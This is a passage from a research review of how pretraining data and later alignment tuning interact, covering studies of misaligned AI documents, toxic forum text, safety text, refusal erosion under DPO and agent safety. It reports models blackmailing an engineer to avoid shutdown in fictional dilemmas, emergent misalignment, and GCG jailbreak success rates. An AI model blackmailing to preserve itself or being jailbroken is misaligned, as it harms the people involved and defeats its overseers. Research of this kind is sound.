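| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Aligned | Final billion tokens | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| None (baseline) | | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | Final billion tokens | 73.5% | 42.6% |

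*Misalignment rate on the same questions. The tuned models had the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt.*

Tuning brought the models closer together, making the most misaligned model better and the most aligned one worse. Before tuning, the odds of a misaligned choice were about 300 times as high in the most misaligned model as in the most aligned one. Afterwards they were about 7 times as high, which means the gap in log-odds shrank to about a third of its original size. When tuning has this effect, a model that starts with very few misaligned choices will tend to get worse, whether or not the tuning data match the test. The millions of ordinary conversations in the tuning data probably dilute whatever the synthetic documents taught, whether that was aligned or misaligned behaviour.

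The pull towards the middle cannot explain why the model with misaligned examples overtook the baseline. This is clearest on the textbook questions, where the two base models had nearly equal misalignment rates of 40.1% and 39.6%. After identical tuning, the rate was 14.5% for the model with misaligned examples and 31.3% for the baseline. Tuning had divided the first model's odds of a misaligned answer by about 4 and the baseline's by only 1.4. Pretraining must have affected how well tuning worked in some way other than by changing the initial misalignment rate.

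Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early in training makes that behaviour easier to target later. The documents may have taught the model to tell the two kinds of action apart, since they also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. Tuning would then only have had to change which kind an assistant picks, while the baseline model, which chose almost at random, still had to learn the difference. This would be a form of strengthening, because tuning would use a distinction that the base model had learned in pretraining but did not act on.

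A single pretraining run is weak evidence for this explanation. When the misaligned examples came only in midtraining or at the very end, the tuned models were worse than the baseline. In the model that had them throughout, the misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, before tuning began, even though the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their set-up that would explain the drop. Their error bars cover variation between question wordings but not between pretraining runs.

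### What late insertion achieved

Adding aligned examples only in the final billion tokens took 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with about 5.5 billion for adding them throughout. The late version looked far better as a base model, but the two were almost identical after tuning (9.4% and 9.3%), so its additional lead was evidently shallow. A developer who tested only the base models would have concluded that late insertion was much better.

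Late insertion is still the better practical choice because it achieved equal results with a tenth of the synthetic data. It also reduced capability slightly less. Average performance on seven benchmarks was 49% for the baseline, 47% with late insertion and 45% with aligned examples throughout. The midtraining-only version did worse than both the earlier and the later one, which no simple theory of timing predicts.

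Removing text about AI helped little once the aligned examples were included. The tuned model's misalignment rate was 7.3% with both measures and 9.3% with the examples alone. The type of text mattered more. In a separate comparison of base models, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents with fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a steadfast AI companion. The stories were much less effective, perhaps because little of their text is about how an AI makes decisions.

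### Further training on harmless and harmful data

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues trained the tuned models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The misalignment rates stayed close to their level at the end of tuning, which contradicts the elasticity that Ji and colleagues described. The model with misaligned examples is the better test of elasticity because its rate had fallen by about half during tuning and could have risen again. The model with aligned examples is a poor test, since its rates before and after tuning were so similar.

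But the additional training may have been too similar to earlier training to change the models much. Its multiple-choice questions had already appeared in midtraining and, in chat format, in SFT. Repeating part of the tuning data could keep a model near its tuned state when new data would not.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned all four models briefly on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. All four developed emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in others. No kind of pretraining gave consistent protection against this harmful data, although the better starting point had survived a longer run of unrelated training. After training on the financial advice, the model with aligned examples was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship.

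### Toxic text that made detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar reversal with toxic language. They pretrained Olmo-1B models on C4, which is web text with most toxic material filtered out, and text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They trained two models for each mixture.

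As expected, the base models became more toxic as the share of training data from 4chan rose, at least up to 20%. Li and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce the toxicity. They tried a prompt asking for respectful language. They also tried steering, which changes no weights but uses probes to find the attention heads that best distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations of 30 of them away from toxicity while the model writes. Finally, they tested SFT on general instruction data and DPO on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs.

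| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean pretraining | ToxiGen, 10% from 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean pretraining | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

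*Toxicity of the models' continuations on a scale from 0 to 100, according to an automatic classifier. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are two sets of prompts.*

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the clean model but finished less toxic under every treatment. Because the ranking reversed, the conclusion holds whether one measures the change in points, percentages or log-odds. The difference was small for SFT and large for DPO. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO lowered the clean model's score by 1.5 points and the 4chan model's by 33. The advantage levelled off when the 4chan share reached 10–15% and shrank at 20%.

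Of the results so far, this is the best evidence that preference tuning can strengthen something learned in pretraining. The model that gained most from DPO was the one that behaved worse beforehand, so DPO cannot have drawn on a habit of writing harmless text. It may have drawn on the ability to recognise toxic text.

Another possible explanation is that the model may learn abuse as part of 4chan's distinctive style. DPO on an AI assistant's polished answers would then move the model away from forum language in general and remove much of the abuse with it. In the clean model, the remaining toxicity would be scattered through ordinary prose, so the same change of style would hardly reduce it. Researchers could test this by adding the same amount of toxic text written in the style of ordinary web pages.

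Li and colleagues also ran the suffix attack GCG on 200 requests from AdvBench, but only against models with and without steering, so the results don't show how DPO or SFT affects attack success. Without steering, the ASR was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the ASRs were 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The difference under steering is 15 requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. Strong steering also made the second model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so some of its failed attacks may have been incoherent answers.

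### A cleaner representation of toxicity

To explain why bad data helped, Li and colleagues start from the idea that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature $i$ as

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf v_j|$$

where each $\mathbf v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is thus a feature's largest cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, with any other feature. Pushing activations along a heavily entangled direction also changes unrelated features. Rare features should suffer most, because training gives the network little reason to keep them apart from common ones.

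One test of the idea used a tiny network with four dimensions that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence. The kinds that were rare in the training data had more entangled directions than the rest, and adding more examples of them reduced the entanglement. In the Olmo models, toxicity probes across all the attention heads were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. However, more heads in the 4chan model reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

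The side effects of steering fit this account less well. A less entangled direction should allow stronger steering with fewer side effects, but strong steering raised the error in predicting ordinary text more in the model with 10% of its data from 4chan (from 2.62 to 3.23) than in the clean model (from 2.60 to 2.88). A fairer comparison uses settings where the two models have similar error, which are medium steering for the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean one (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3).

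Li and colleagues also did not examine the network after DPO, so the link between cleaner representations and better preference tuning is an inference. This inference is consistent with Im and Li's theoretical result that DPO learns a preference faster when the embeddings already distinguish the relevant answers. It would also help explain why SafeLM's developers got a slightly less safe model when they removed every risky document.

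### Documents about good behaviour before tuning

Developers of large models have begun to add a training stage between pretraining and alignment tuning, in which the model trains on documents about how an AI should behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this method for its Claude models. The aim was to reduce what the paper calls agentic misalignment, measured in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works with a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and can blackmail him to prevent it.

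Researchers trained a base model on stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general conversations. With a large and carefully written set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not deal with blackmail or similar dilemmas.

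Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from gaps in safety tuning. Almost all of the relevant tuning data for Claude 4 were conversations in which the model had no tools. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, which draws heavily on science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a different name. Their view is close to the overlay hypothesis, with safety tuning overriding the pretrained model's behavior in some situations but not others. The documents improve the pretrained model underneath the overlay.

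Kutasov and colleagues also prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three with the constitution documents and one without, and trained them all with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions with the documents kept their lead. The post describes this as a positive interaction with reinforcement learning, which sounds like strengthening, but the final model would also be better if the two benefits only added together. Evidence of strengthening would be a lead that widened in log-odds during the same training. Elsewhere the post describes the benefits of the documents, SFT and reinforcement learning as stacking, and addition is the more cautious reading. The experiments used SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

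Anthropic saw a significant effect from only 14 million tokens of stories, while Tice and colleagues got poor results from hundreds of millions of tokens of fiction. Differences in the stories may explain this. Anthropic had a model write stories to match the constitution, and many of them narrate the AI's reasons for its decisions. The Claude models are also far more capable than the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the other study, and may generalise better from a story to a situation that does not resemble it.

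The same post shows how narrow the effect of tuning can be. SFT on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in dilemmas much like the test lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a person facing a dilemma, lowered the rate just as much and also improved results on a broader audit.

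In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey, who works at the same company, was less hopeful, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a post about research plans, and it does not contradict the measured fall in blackmail. But the May results already showed signs of the problem. After training on the documents, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself, and the blackmail rate was still high at 19%.

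### How little conflicting data it takes

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, in which a base model trains on documents about its intended behaviour so that later alignment tuning generalises as intended. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* as the first work to show that such documents can improve behaviour in situations absent from the tuning data. They confirmed the basic effect in new experiments and then looked for its limits, using models of up to 110 billion parameters.

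Baines and colleagues set their main experiment in an invented shipping business, where the model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained one base model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then went through the same SFT on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. The tuning data therefore didn't favour either motive, and the documents determined which one the models followed when the two conflicted. Among the largest models, the one trained on charter documents followed the charter in 90% of these conflicts, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit in 92%.

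They then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the model chooses profit over the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. The large effect of so few examples is less surprising given that only those 164 assignments showed which motive to follow. Still, real tuning data are likely to contain a few examples that conflict with a developer's intentions.

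The documents also improved compliance with rules that the SFT data did not demonstrate. In another experiment, the SFT data covered only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of an AI following them.

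Together, the shipping experiments show a better starting point that later training can easily overwrite. How much of it survives also depends on the training method. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when SFT came next, but by only 8 when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They also cite an OpenAI study in which the effects of such documents mostly disappeared during training for reasoning, whereas in Anthropic's work they lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's later training rewarded the behaviour the documents described.

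## Preference tuning that rewards only helpfulness

Preference tuning can also remove refusals when its data are unrelated to safety. Developers of many open models use UltraFeedback, the general set of preference pairs used in the 4chan experiment, although *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) notes that the dataset does little for safety.

### Six endings to one pretraining run

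Lu and colleagues tested whether the last text in pretraining affects how many refusals a model loses in this kind of tuning. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint from about 49 billion tokens into pretraining and trained each on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO used each copy's own SFT checkpoint as the reference model, with $\beta = 0.1$.

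The safety text was not a collection of refusals. It described harmful scenarios, gave unsafe draft answers, and then criticised or revised them.

Besides erosion, Lu and colleagues measured protection, which is how much less refusal a copy lost than the one that ended on ordinary web text. Let $R_b$ be the share of requests in test set $b$ that a model refuses, and let $c$ be the kind of text that ended its pretraining. Then

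$$E_b(c)=R_b(\text{SFT}_c)-R_b(\text{DPO}_c),\qquad P_b(c)=E_b(\text{web})-E_b(c)$$

where $E_b$ is erosion and $P_b$ is protection.

| Test set | Erosion, web ending | Erosion, safety ending | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

*Percentage points, averaged over three runs of SFT and DPO. Lu and colleagues removed test requests that also appeared in the sources of the safety text, including nearly a fifth of BeaverTails.*

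After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of the harmful requests and the safety copy refused 88.2%. After DPO, the rates fell to about 57% and 64%. The safety copy's rate fell less both in percentage points and in log-odds (1.43 compared with 1.85).

After SFT, refusal rates varied across the six copies slightly more than chance would explain. But the safety copy started with a slightly lower rate than the web copy, so a higher starting rate cannot explain its better result.

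### Which text protects, and when

| Last 500 million tokens | Protection compared with ordinary web text |
|---|---|
| Web pages chosen by a different quality filter (DCLM) | None |
| Mathematical web pages | None |
| Text about norms, such as AI guidelines and surveys of people's values | Slight on two test sets, negative on BeaverTails |
| Synthetic educational text | Large on XSTest, some on BeaverTails, little on AdvBench |
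| Safety text | Positive on all three |

The text about norms contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text but protected refusals much less, so copying such phrases is unlikely to explain the safety text's effect. Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals are harder to erode when a model has also learned the reasoning behind them.

The result for synthetic educational text weakens that suggestion. This text has no special connection with safety, yet after DPO the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate that was not significantly different from the safety copy's. With three runs per copy, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the evidence that safety text works better than ordinary text is stronger than the evidence that only safety text works.

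Extra training alone also gave some protection. A copy that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT lost 37.8 points in DPO, while the web copy lost 32.2. The safety corpus had only 219 million distinct tokens, so the main run went through it more than twice, but a single pass gave nearly the same protection.

The order of the training text made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same DCLM web pages, in opposite orders. The copy trained on the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three test sets. The copy trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, which is no better than having no safety text. The 500 million tokens of web pages that followed the safety text had apparently cancelled its benefit.

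This need not conflict with SafeLM's results or with those of Sam and colleagues, who often got the safest models by introducing safety text after 20% of pretraining. They varied when the safety text was introduced but kept it in the mixture until the end, so every model that had any was still training on it when pretraining stopped. The order experiment instead varied whether the safety text stopped before the end of pretraining.

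### The same pattern under other kinds of tuning

| Model and later training | Refusal lost, web ending | Refusal lost, safety ending |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Pythia-1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B, reinforcement learning on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 |

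*Average percentage points over the three test sets.*

The results for Pythia-1B, which is from a different model family, are less clean because its two copies had different refusal rates before DPO. After SFT, the web copy refused 84.3% of the requests and the safety copy 79.6%. DPO reversed the order, lowering the web copy's rate to 59.0% and the safety copy's to 69.1%.

The Chatbot Arena data are votes by people who compared two chatbots' answers. Lu and colleagues had only about 20,000 usable comparisons, enough for 160 training steps instead of 469. The shorter training probably explains much of the smaller loss.

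The reinforcement learning used GRPO, a method that has the model write several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The two tasks were finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Countdown, which involves combining several numbers to reach a target. The rewards depended only on the arithmetic. The web and safety copies learned the first task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so the safety copy did not keep its refusals by learning less.

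These repetitions matter because Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO three times but apparently trained each ending only once, so the error bars on the main result do not cover chance differences between pretraining runs. The Pythia models, the single-pass copy and the order experiment each needed new pretraining, and all three favoured the safety text.

### A weaker effect in fully trained models

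Five hundred million tokens is about 1% of the pretraining completed by the 49-billion-token checkpoint. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount to later checkpoints, the protection faded.

| Pretraining before the final text | Final text as a share of it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

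*These figures use the full test sets, which is why the first is 9.1 and not 8.2.*

The middle figure can't be distinguished from zero because its standard deviation across runs was 4.5 points. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the shrinking share. To support this, they returned to the early checkpoint and reduced the amount of final text. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens, or 0.1%, but almost disappeared with 5 million. However, this check reduced the absolute amount of safety text along with its share, so either could explain the result.

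There may also have been less loss to prevent in the later models. After the same DPO, the copy trained on 4 trillion tokens, ending with web text, still refused about 85% of the harmful requests, compared with 57% for the early copy. Even if it had refused every request after SFT, it would have lost only 15 points. Longer pretraining on ordinary text seems to have preserved more refusals than the safety text did. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the 32-point loss is probably a poor guide to how helpfulness tuning affects them. Olmo 3's unsafe rate, for instance, rose by only two to four points during DPO.

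### More refusals but hardly less harm

The safety ending preserved mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. Lu and colleagues measured protection on two parts of OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and found 11.3 points for toxic requests and 13.5 for harmless or borderline requests that sound dangerous. If a model refuses too much after SFT, some of the refusals that DPO removes are mistaken, and losing those is an improvement. On Pythia, though, the two copies refused harmless requests equally often after DPO (about 38%), so the protection does not always bring more mistaken refusals.

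The safety copy also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability benchmarks. The gap existed before DPO, which suggests that the pretraining text caused it.

A more serious limitation is that a classifier of harmful answers found at most a weak difference between the two copies. The safety copy refused more often, but the additional answers the web copy gave were evidently seldom harmful enough to count. This is plausible for a model of this size and training. It scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, so its attempt at a dangerous recipe may be useless. The 8-point difference in refusal therefore doesn't imply an equal difference in ASR, and only a more capable model could show whether more refusals lead to a lower ASR.

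### Hidden dependence without strengthening

Two models that looked alike after SFT thus behaved differently after identical DPO because of text they were trained on before either stage. DPO made all the copies refuse less, and none of its pairs were included to teach refusal, so this result is not evidence that DPO strengthened safety. The safety text made the refusals from SFT last longer but did not produce them, since the copy that skipped the final 500 million tokens refused 87.6% of harmful requests after the same SFT. This is compatible with overlay, if an overlay can last longer on some base models than on others. A test of strengthening would need to tune the same copies on preference pairs that favor refusal.

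The cause inside the network is unknown. DPO changed the two copies' weights by practically the same amount and shifted their activations about equally far, so the safety copy did not keep its refusals by changing less overall. Activations along the refusal direction did not clearly separate the copies either. Lu and colleagues ran these checks on only one pair of models.

One possible explanation is that refusal rates don't measure how firmly a model refuses. In these tests the models always wrote the most likely next token, so a slight preference for "I'm sorry" produced a refusal just as a strong one did. Hypothetically, a refusing first word might lead a complying one by 1.0 in log-probability in the web copy and by 2.5 in the safety copy, so both would refuse. If DPO then lowered the lead by the same 1.5 in each, the web copy would comply and the safety copy would still refuse. If this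 explanation is right, a developer could detect the difference before DPO by looking at the probability the model assigns to a refusal instead of the refusal rate.

### Agents that kept their caution

Safety appeared much more durable in a study of AI agents. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B, first on safety and then on helpfulness. All four models had already been through their developers' post-training.

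The test was ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools such as a hospital's records system. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose without saying by how much. Qwen guessed a dose and entered it in the records, but after safety training it asked the user for the amount. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

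The four models were already unsafe on these tasks, because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected to start from safe models and see helpfulness training make them less safe, and so first made them safer with DPO. The preference pairs came from attempts by 27 models at half of the tasks, and the other half was used for testing.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
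|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

*Averages over the four models and two scoring models at $\beta=0.05$, calculated from Plaut's published scores.*

To express how much of the safety training lasted, Plaut compared the models with ones trained on helpfulness alone:

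$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

where $S$ is the safety score. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training took nothing away, and 0 means that it undid the safety training completely. The average was 0.84 at both values of $\beta$ that Plaut tried, 0.05 and 0.1.

| Model | Persistence at $\beta=0.05$ | Persistence at $\beta=0.1$ |
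|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 |

All the runs used LoRA, and quadrupling its rank gave similar averages (0.80 and 0.92). When the training order was reversed, hardly any helpfulness remained after safety training (the corresponding averages were 0.11 and 0.04).

The choice of scoring model mattered more. Plaut trained each model on one scorer's preferences and had the other scorer judge the result, so a model could not succeed by learning one scorer's quirks. At $\beta=0.05$, all of the safety gain lasted according to Qwen 3 32B's scores, and about 72% of it lasted according to GPT-5 mini's. The training data also differed, so the gap may come from either the judge or the data.

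### Why the two results may not conflict

The helpfulness training was weak. It left the average helpfulness score unchanged at about 2.2 when applied alone, and it recovered less than a fifth of the helpfulness lost in safety training when applied afterward. Plaut doubts that the training was simply ineffective but does not rule it out, and these averages make that explanation look more likely. Training this weak is only a mild test of whether the effects of earlier safety training last.

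On these tasks, an agent also seldom had to be less safe to be more helpful. Among the attempts that supplied the preference pairs, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated ($R^2=0.01$). For example, an agent that looks up the patient's records and then asks about the dose can score well on both. The two conflict more directly when the safe response is to refuse. Even so, Plaut's trained models did not learn strategies that were both safe and helpful. Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness had a strong negative correlation ($R^2=0.77$), including in runs that rewarded the two together.

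The contrast also looks larger than it is because the studies use different measures. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the web copy kept 64% of its original refusal rate through DPO and the safety copy kept 73%. These would be their persistence scores if a model trained on UltraFeedback alone never refused, and 64% equals the lowest of Plaut's results. If such a model sometimes refused, the true scores would be lower. The remaining difference could easily come from the models, since Plaut's were larger and had far more pretraining than Lu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, which stopped at 49 billion tokens.

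### When later preferences undo earlier ones

The content of the preference data probably matters most. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, running this sequence separately on two datasets. They measured the margin between harmless and harmful answers relative to the original model. Helpfulness training lowered this margin from 0.925 to 0.707 with HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, but raised it from 14.07 to 16.93 with PKU-SafeRLHF.

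Bhandari and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the much stronger harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF. Their other runs suggest a simpler reason, which is that "helpfulness" in PKU-SafeRLHF already favoured harmless answers and so did not conflict with the earlier training. When they trained the original model on helpfulness alone, the PKU-SafeRLHF data increased its preference for harmless answers, while the HH-RLHF data reduced it. All of these figures are margins on fixed pairs of answers, and such margins can change without any change in what a model writes, as happened with the Portuguese model.

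The ideal solution to a KL-penalised objective makes the role of content precise. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analysed it for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but DPO has an ideal solution of the same form. For a given request, let $s$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and let $w=e^{r/\beta}$ be the factor by which tuning reweights an answer with reward $r$. The change in the share of safe answers is then

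$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

where both quantities are taken over the reference model's answers. If refusals of the phishing request earn less than finished emails, the covariance is negative and safety falls. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same on average, as they should when the reward is only for correct arithmetic, it is zero and nothing changes.

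Yet training on arithmetic lowered the refusal rate of the web copy of OLMo-2-1B by 17 points. Like the odds formula for DPO, this formula leaves out how training on one request affects the answers to others.

Cho and colleagues found less damage in larger models. On average, reinforcement learning on mathematics or code slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers in Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, while SFT on reasoning examples raised it by about 25 percentage points. But the average for reinforcement learning includes models that had little safety to lose, such as a mathematics model whose rate on the largest test set fell from 63% to 38%. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 9.9% to 15.7%, a smaller increase than with SFT, which raised it to 27.5% with one dataset and 50.3% with another.

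The size of the update also affects how many refusals a model loses. When Lu and colleagues lowered DPO's learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, both copies lost fewer. The safety copy still lost fewer than the web copy, but the two finished with similar refusal rates.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the starting (reference) model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. Both it and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) find that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, which *RL's Razor* attributes to the model training on its own answers in reinforcement learning. Standard DPO learns from answers written in advance, so it may not share that advantage.

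However, distance alone does not explain why safety text protected the model. On a rough measure of KL divergence, the safety copy moved about 10% less than the web copy during DPO, but its refusal rate fell by 25% fewer points. Distance alone does not explain Plaut's result either. Plaut points out that the penalty for moving away from the reference model was equally strong in both stages, yet the safety stage changed the models far more than the helpfulness stage did.

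Neither experiment shows whether safety from pretraining lasts longer than safety from tuning. The refusals that UltraFeedback weakened came from SFT, and the caution that Plaut's agents kept came from the preceding DPO stage. A direct comparison would apply the same helpfulness tuning to two models that refuse equally often and equally firmly, one mainly because of its pretraining and the other mainly because of SFT.
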